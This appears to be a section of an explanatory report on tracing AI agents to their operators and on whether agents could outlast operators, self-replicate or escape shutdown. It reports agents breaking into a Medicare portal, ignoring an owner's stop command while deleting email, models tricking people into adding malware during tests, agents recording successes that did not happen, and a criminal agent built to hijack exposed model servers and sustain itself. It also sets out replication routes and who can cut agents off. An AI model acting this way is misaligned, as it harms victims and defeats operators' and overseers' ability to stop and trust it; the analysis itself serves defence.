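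None of these laws would require a hobbyist to report anything. Andrew chose to warn the booking software's supplier, and MJ Rathbun's operator chose to come forward, anonymously and days late. Extending the reporting rules to every hobbyist would be unworkable and would mostly produce reports about trivial mistakes. A simpler rule might require operators to tell the affected person or site when they learn that their agent has damaged something, much as drivers have to stop after hitting a parked car.

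### Can records tie an agent to its operator?

All these legal routes work only if the injured person can find somebody to sue or report. Proposals to make that easier mostly involve identifiers for agents, signed web requests, registration with platforms, and logs.

An agent identifier is a unique label that an agent presents wherever it operates, like a car's number plate. A label that is only a line of text is easy to copy or invent, just as a scraper can identify itself as Chrome. The identifier's usefulness therefore depends on an issuer that checks who the operator is and records which identifier belongs to them.

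Signed requests make the label hard to forge. The operator, or the company running the agent, creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a known web address. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request, and the signature covers details such as the site's name and the time. The site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. Producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible, and including the site and time stops anyone from reusing a copied signature on another site or much later.

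A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed the request. It doesn't show whether a model, a script or a person composed it, and it identifies the key's owner only if someone trustworthy has checked who that is. A thief who copies the agent's folder may get the key too, so a separate program that the model can't alter should do the signing. Otherwise, an agent trying to get round a block might send a request without its signature.

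The site where an agent acts can run the check at registration, by requiring a name, a verified phone number or a payment card before an account may publish or change anything. Weak registration, like Moltbook's, achieves little. GitHub's terms make the person who sets up an automated account responsible for what it does, but a working email address is enough to open one.

Logs record what happened during a run, which a signature can't. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations log agents' actions and outcomes and have a way to interrupt them. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that oversight has to rely on records the agent can't modify rather than on its own reports. Operators can edit logs too, and one remedy is to compute a hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log, and deposit it with an outside party.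 The operator keeps the log private but can't rewrite it later without detection. The hash doesn't prove that the log was complete or accurate in the first place.

| Measure | What it can prove | Would it have helped in the gym case? | Would it have helped in the Medicare case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier with a checked owner | Which operator registered the agent | Little; the agent was booking for a known member | Yes, if someone had examined the portal's records |
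| Signed request | Who held the key that signed it | Little | Yes, with the same condition |
| Registration with the site | Who opened the account | Little | No; the agent got in without an account |
| Retained logs | What the agent received and did | Yes, to confirm or refute Andrew's story | Yes; OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records |

Logs help most in both cases, because the question in each was what the agent had done and why. Identification matters more for an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator never gave a name.

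#### Privacy

Compulsory identification would hurt people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist's source or someone researching an illness. If an agent uses one key everywhere, the sites it visits can combine their records and reconstruct much of its owner's life.

Most of the privacy risk of linking agents to their owners is avoidable. An agent can use a different key for each site, and the issuer can keep the owner's name confidential unless a court orders its release. Sites can let anyone read anonymously and ask for identification only before an account publishes, pays or changes someone else's data. The issuer's database remains a risk, because a security hole like Moltbook's could expose every owner at once.

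Logs are more sensitive than names, since a personal agent's records can include its owner's email, health and bank details. Operators can avoid much of that privacy risk by keeping the logs on their own machines and depositing only the hash. A rule could also require them to keep the agent's actions and what triggered them for, say, 90 days, but not every document the model read. A shorter limit of 30 days might have erased the evidence of the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to record.

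#### Open-source frameworks

If the law required OpenClaw to sign every request, anyone could delete the signing code and share the altered version. Volunteers would carry the legal burden, while the operators most worth identifying would use that version. Developers can reasonably include signing and logging that are on by default, which would cover the many people who never change their settings.

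Binding duties are a better fit for companies that sell something, such as managed hosts, model providers and shops that sell computers with an agent preinstalled, because they have customers, payment records and lawyers. A model provider's billing records can already link a model call to a paying account. If an operator splits the calls between providers, each provider still has records of the calls it handled. Running an open-weight model locally creates no such records.

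#### Operators who won't comply

Criminals won't register their agents, or will register them with stolen identities. Sites can't enforce a signing rule by rejecting every unsigned agent, because they can't reliably tell which unsigned visitors are agents.

Signatures work better as a way to earn trust. A shop could let signed agents from known operators place orders quickly and hold everyone else to lower limits. That gives honest operators a reason to sign without requiring the shop to identify the rest. The commercial danger is that sites could end up accepting signatures from only a few large companies, which would shut out people who run their own agents at home.

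A rule about actions would remove the need to sort visitors. Anyone who cancels a booking would have to be signed in as the member who made it, and anyone who publishes under an account would answer for what appears there, whether they wrote it or left software to write it. The gym's supplier could have enforced the sign-in requirement in August without having to define an agent.

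## Can an agent outlast its operator, and who could stop it?

Legal duties only work while somebody is there to carry them out. An agent on a rented server doesn't need its operator to start each run, so it can keep working after the operator has lost interest, changed jobs or died, as long as the bills get paid and the logins stay valid.

"Rogue agent" can mean an agent whose operator has forgotten it, one whose operator gives it orders every day but is unknown to everyone it affects, or one that obtains its own money and computing and doesn't depend on an operator. Each needs a different remedy. Forgotten agents almost certainly exist already, and MJ Rathbun was an agent with an unknown operator. There is no well-documented case of an agent supporting itself for long.

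### Forgotten agents

Suppose an employee of the bracket manufacturer lets the price agent reorder brackets when stock runs low, and then leaves the company. A script would break when the supplier changed its order form, but the agent may well carry on, making new decisions based on an instruction that nobody has reread. If the supplier discontinues the 40 mm bracket, the agent may pick a substitute, and if the supplier closes the account, the agent may look for another supplier.

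A botnet abandoned by its controller behaves more like a scripted bot than an agent. Its machines keep checking for commands that never come. If the malware also spreads by itself, it can exploit only the security flaws its author knew about, so it spreads less as people patch their computers. An agent can adapt to more changes, but someone has to pay for its model, whereas the owners of infected machines unknowingly pay for a botnet's computing.

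Most forgotten agents probably stop when the money for model calls runs out. An agent that spends $50 a month would use up $200 of prepaid credit in four months. If it charges a company card, it can run until the card expires, which may take years, because $50 is easy to miss among other cloud bills. An agent can also stop because its login expires, it hits repeated errors, or the provider retires its model. A spending cap, or an end date that a person has to renew, would stop a forgotten agent more predictably.

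### Unknown operators

A website can stop an agent from using its site without knowing who operates it. GitHub, for example, could have suspended MJ Rathbun's account without identifying the person behind it. A verified agent identifier would make the operator easier to trace.

It is harder to stop an operator who stays free from starting again. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the example of Emotet, a widespread piece of malware. Police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. An agent would be easier to restore, because the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up only about 50 kilobytes. An operator with a copy of those files could have the same agent, with the same notes and persona, running on another host the same day.

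### What an agent would need to support itself

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) set a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system reaches it if it can make money, buy more computing power with it, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and change its approach when a strategy fails. It doesn't need to be able to steal its own weights (the numbers learned in training), because a person might already have leaked them. In November 2024, METR analysed the same danger under the name "rogue replication".

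Under that definition, the model itself moves from machine to machine. It would be much easier for an OpenClaw agent to copy its text files to a new server and keep calling the same remote model. *Personality self-replicators* gives a harmless example in which Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her hosting account to create a server, installs OpenClaw and copies its files across. A large model's weights might take up a terabyte, or 20 million times as much space as the agent's files. Copying the agent is easy because the model stays where it is, but this also means the agent depends entirely on whoever supplies the model.

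#### A machine

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures some of the abilities needed for replication, such as obtaining computing power, with a set of tests called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but only in controlled, simplified settings. The institute considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

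These results cover models released up to October 2025, which are now well behind the best. In the same report, the success rate on hour-long software tasks was just over 40%, while recent models can finish tasks that take a person a week. Keeping a server running for a month is probably much less of an obstacle than it was. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a May 2026 report by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. Palisade found that models could copy themselves to other machines without human help.

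#### Money and accounts

The evidence on whether agents can earn an income is mostly anecdotal. Meyer (2026), in *When AI Goes Rogue*, retells the story of Fabrius, an OpenClaw agent whose owner, the engineer Dan Botero, let it explore what it could do. Botero suggested a government job. Fabrius instead applied to write advertising copy for a company that sells menopause supplements, and completed a trial assignment. The hiring manager turned it down because the writing was "too AI obvious". Fabrius also tried to set up a company, which required a Social Security number, but Botero refused to give it his.

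Even one small writing job a month could have covered a modest agent's costs. The identity check was a more serious obstacle, since opening a bank account generally requires one too. Cryptocurrency avoids that check, and *Personality self-replicators* describes many experiments in which agents try to earn money by issuing digital tokens, betting on prediction markets or doing gig work. Many fail and some seem to succeed, but according to the essay, it is very hard to tell the successes from hype, since one of the products on sale is a guide to making money with OpenClaw.

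People may also help an agent keep running. The essay mentions a developer who wanted to build self-replicating agents and release them on purpose. An agent with a willing human partner doesn't need to pass an identity check itself.

#### A reason to try

An agent that can copy itself still needs a reason to do so. At the end of 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Since then, agents have taken many other steps that nobody asked for. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that during AISI cybersecurity tests in summer 2026, two leading models tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source project. Because the models were being tested on cybersecurity, the incident is poor evidence about whether an agent would act to keep itself running. But an instruction such as "make sure this service never goes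 down" might be enough to make an agent copy itself, even if it has no survival instinct.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types that news reports tend to run together. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to someone else's system, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment where the agent is supposed to stay. Both had happened by October 2026, and Sourbut's main example is an attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Full escape, in which an AI system keeps operating outside its developer's control, and insider infiltration were still hypothetical.

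An agent that breaks out of its sandbox for an afternoon still runs on its developer's machines, so the developer can switch it off. A persistent agent on a rented server doesn't need to break out, because its operator has already given it access to the open internet and a bank card.

### An agent built to run on other people's models

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent that its operators had designed to get its model access from strangers. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model anyone could use. That summer, the agent connected to the decoy and sent its complete instructions, as an agent has to do with any model.

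The agent's instructions authorised up to 100,000 steps without human approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the agent was to find vulnerable systems, steal credentials, install cryptocurrency-mining software, reinfect cleaned machines, and look for more access to AI models. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec called this "a design meant to sustain itself" because each break-in could pay for the next.

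At the average price and pace of Peter Steinberger's agents, 100,000 steps would take 39 days and cost $17,000. On the cheapest model in the earlier cost table, they might cost $100, but the victim would pay in either case. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the operators also stay anonymous and avoid provider bans on their own accounts.

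The finding is good evidence of what somebody intended but weak evidence of what the agent could do. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the decoy recorded the instructions but never carried out the agent's requests. TechRadar calls the campaign "rather widespread" but points out that Symantec gave no number of victims. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for open models or trying stolen keys, and nothing links them all to this agent. The Russian report *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, from iXBT Live, says the researchers had no evidence that the agent had been used in large real attacks.

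The agent was a criminal's tool that ran with very little supervision. Its operators wrote its instructions and stood to collect the proceeds. If they disappeared, it might carry on until it reached its step limit or lost its last source of model access, but nobody has shown how long that would take.

Other cases make the design more believable. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* (2026) reports that three operators used the company's decoy servers as the AI model behind their own tools between March and May. Two of the tools were autonomous programs for testing or breaking security. Amazon recorded agents collecting keys to AI services from early October to mid-November, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. The agents checked which keys worked and kept those for later. Amazon could not confirm every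 success the agents recorded, and agents sometimes report things that didn't happen.

An agent could buy stolen access to models instead of stealing it itself. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) describes a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% off and took cryptocurrency. Many model servers are also openly reachable. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports a count of 175,000 such servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. About half could take actions as well as produce text. Many probably run small models that would lose track of a long job, so far fewer could likely support a capable agent.

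### Who can cut an agent off?

Each thing an agent depends on gives somebody a way to stop it.

| Who | What they can cut | How fast, once they decide to | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The program or the machine | Seconds | Copies on other machines |
| Host | The server | Probably minutes | The agent's files, if another copy exists |
| Model provider | The key or account | At once for new calls | An agent that can switch to another model |
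| Platform | The agent's account there | At once | Accounts on other platforms |
| Payment firm | The card | At once for new charges, though a service may run until the next bill | Prepaid credit, cryptocurrency, stolen access |

The operator can stop an agent faster than anyone else only when they can reach the machine it runs on. When Summer Yue's agent was deleting her email, she first told it to stop from her phone, and it kept going. A message to an agent is just more text for the model unless the framework intercepts it. An operator therefore needs a way to stop the framework itself remotely, such as the hosting company's control panel.

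Before anyone else can stop an agent, they have to find out about it, which is usually the slowest step. A company can be slow to do this even with its own agents, as OpenAI was in the Medicare case. A host has less information, because a misbehaving agent uses few resources and looks like any other small web application that calls a language model. *Personality self-replicators* suggests that hosts plan how to detect servers that often contact model providers, and then watch those servers for dangerous behaviour. Checking only for frequent model calls would mostly flag ordinary customers, just as a website's agent detector produces mostly false alarms when agents are rare.

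Noticing a leak doesn't always lead to quick action either. In 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked one of its Amazon cloud keys to see who would use it. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that the first attempts came within minutes. Amazon told Permiso about the leak the same day but did not restrict the key until August 1, about five weeks after the experiment began. The heaviest use, more than 75,000 prompts in two days, started about 40 days after the leak, around the time of the restriction or just after it. Amazon told SC Media that its services had worked as designed. The test is two years old, and Permiso left the key active on purpose, which a normal customer would not do after a warning.

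A model provider can refuse individual requests as well as close accounts. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin, describes an attacker who had set up Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents but used neither for the attacks. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the forbidden requests and the company eventually disabled a linked account, but the attacker ran the campaign on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead.

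Payment firms can easily block a card, but they have no such control over cryptocurrency, and an agent might move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. *Personality self-replicators* also raises the possibility of disabling agents through security flaws in their framework. That would be drastic, since it would mean breaking into other people's computers, and well-behaved agents run on the same framework.

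### When the model runs on private hardware

An operator with an open-weight model and a suitable computer can run an agent without a model provider or hosting company. ThreatDown (2026), a security vendor's report, warns that versions of these models altered to stop refusing harmful requests "leave nothing to monitor, log, intercept, or restrict" when run locally.

That is true of the model but less true of the agent, which has to send something over the internet to affect anyone else. Websites can block it, platforms can suspend its accounts, and the internet provider can disconnect the household. Police can trace the connection and seize the computer. These steps are slower than closing a model account, and an operator can hide the connection, so they suit a serious crime better than an insulting article.

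Private hardware also belongs to someone. An agent can copy a folder, but it can't easily buy a graphics card, plug it in and pay the electricity bill. A self-supporting agent with an open-weight model would more likely rent a large server, which would cost much more and make it dependent on a host again, or use somebody else's open server. The exception would be a hosting network with nobody in charge. *Personality self-replicators* discusses Moltbunker, a project that promised to let agents run copies of themselves across many machines "without centralized gatekeepers". The essay describes it as a likely cryptocurrency scam, but includes a prediction from March that a working equivalent could well appear within a year.

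Open-weight models are catching up, too. In 2026, AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a provider's safeguards stop a capable closed model from running an attack, an attacker may have a similarly skilled open model without those safeguards about six months later.

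### Could the numbers become large?

The case for serious risk depends on agents copying themselves faster than people can shut them down. The number of self-copying agents from one month to the next would follow a simple rule:

agents next month = agents this month × (1 + new copies per agent − share shut down)

Suppose each agent earns $60 a month and spends $50 on its server and model. If starting a copy also costs $50, each agent's $10 surplus pays for 0.2 new copies a month. If hosts and providers shut down 30% of the agents each month, a population of 1,000 shrinks to about 280 in a year. If they shut down only 10%, it grows to about 3,100. These figures are invented, but they show how a change in the shutdown rate can turn decline into growth.

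Those who worry about scale also point out that the copies would not stay the same. Each agent edits its own files, so the copies would change in different ways, and the versions that copied themselves most and got caught least would become the most common. *Personality self-replicators* compares this to evolution. No agent would need to plan its own survival, and the original operator's intentions would soon hardly matter. The essay recommends preparing before such agents spread, because a varied population would be harder to stop than the first few.

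Running costs are a strong reason to doubt that an agent could outlast its operator for long. If an agent earns $60 and spends $50, a small price rise or a bad month is enough to shut it down, and an agent on a large model would need to earn hundreds of dollars. Agents that all rely on one provider's model could also disappear together when that provider changes a filter. Selection needs many generations, and a population of a few dozen agents may never reach that many. Operators of ordinary OpenClaw agents also find them fairly passive and inclined to ask before doing anything new.

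Agents also make careless mistakes that give them away. UT Austin RSOC reports that in the campaign that used DeepSeek's model, the agent started a file server in its home folder and exposed the entire operation to anyone who looked. A human criminal might have done the same, but an unattended agent has nobody to notice the mistake and correct it. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, so carelessness is a weaker protection in the long run than cost.

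Even *Personality self-replicators*, which takes the threat seriously, compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses: scams, spam, stolen computing power and the expense of defending against them. It doesn't regard these agents as a probable threat to humanity's existence, partly because they can't copy the model they run on. That reassurance weakens if agents come to run on open-weight models, which they could copy along with themselves.

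The cost argument fails when an agent uses stolen access. An agent that doesn't pay for its model has no break-even point, so the number of copies depends on how fast it finds open servers compared with how fast their owners close them. Techzine reports that attempts to exploit an exposed model begin within hours of its appearance in public scan results. But owners have an easy remedy, because the agent Symantec caught needed no software flaw, according to Infobae, only a model server connected to the internet without a password. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so its developers could eliminate many open servers by changing that setting, without finding any agents.
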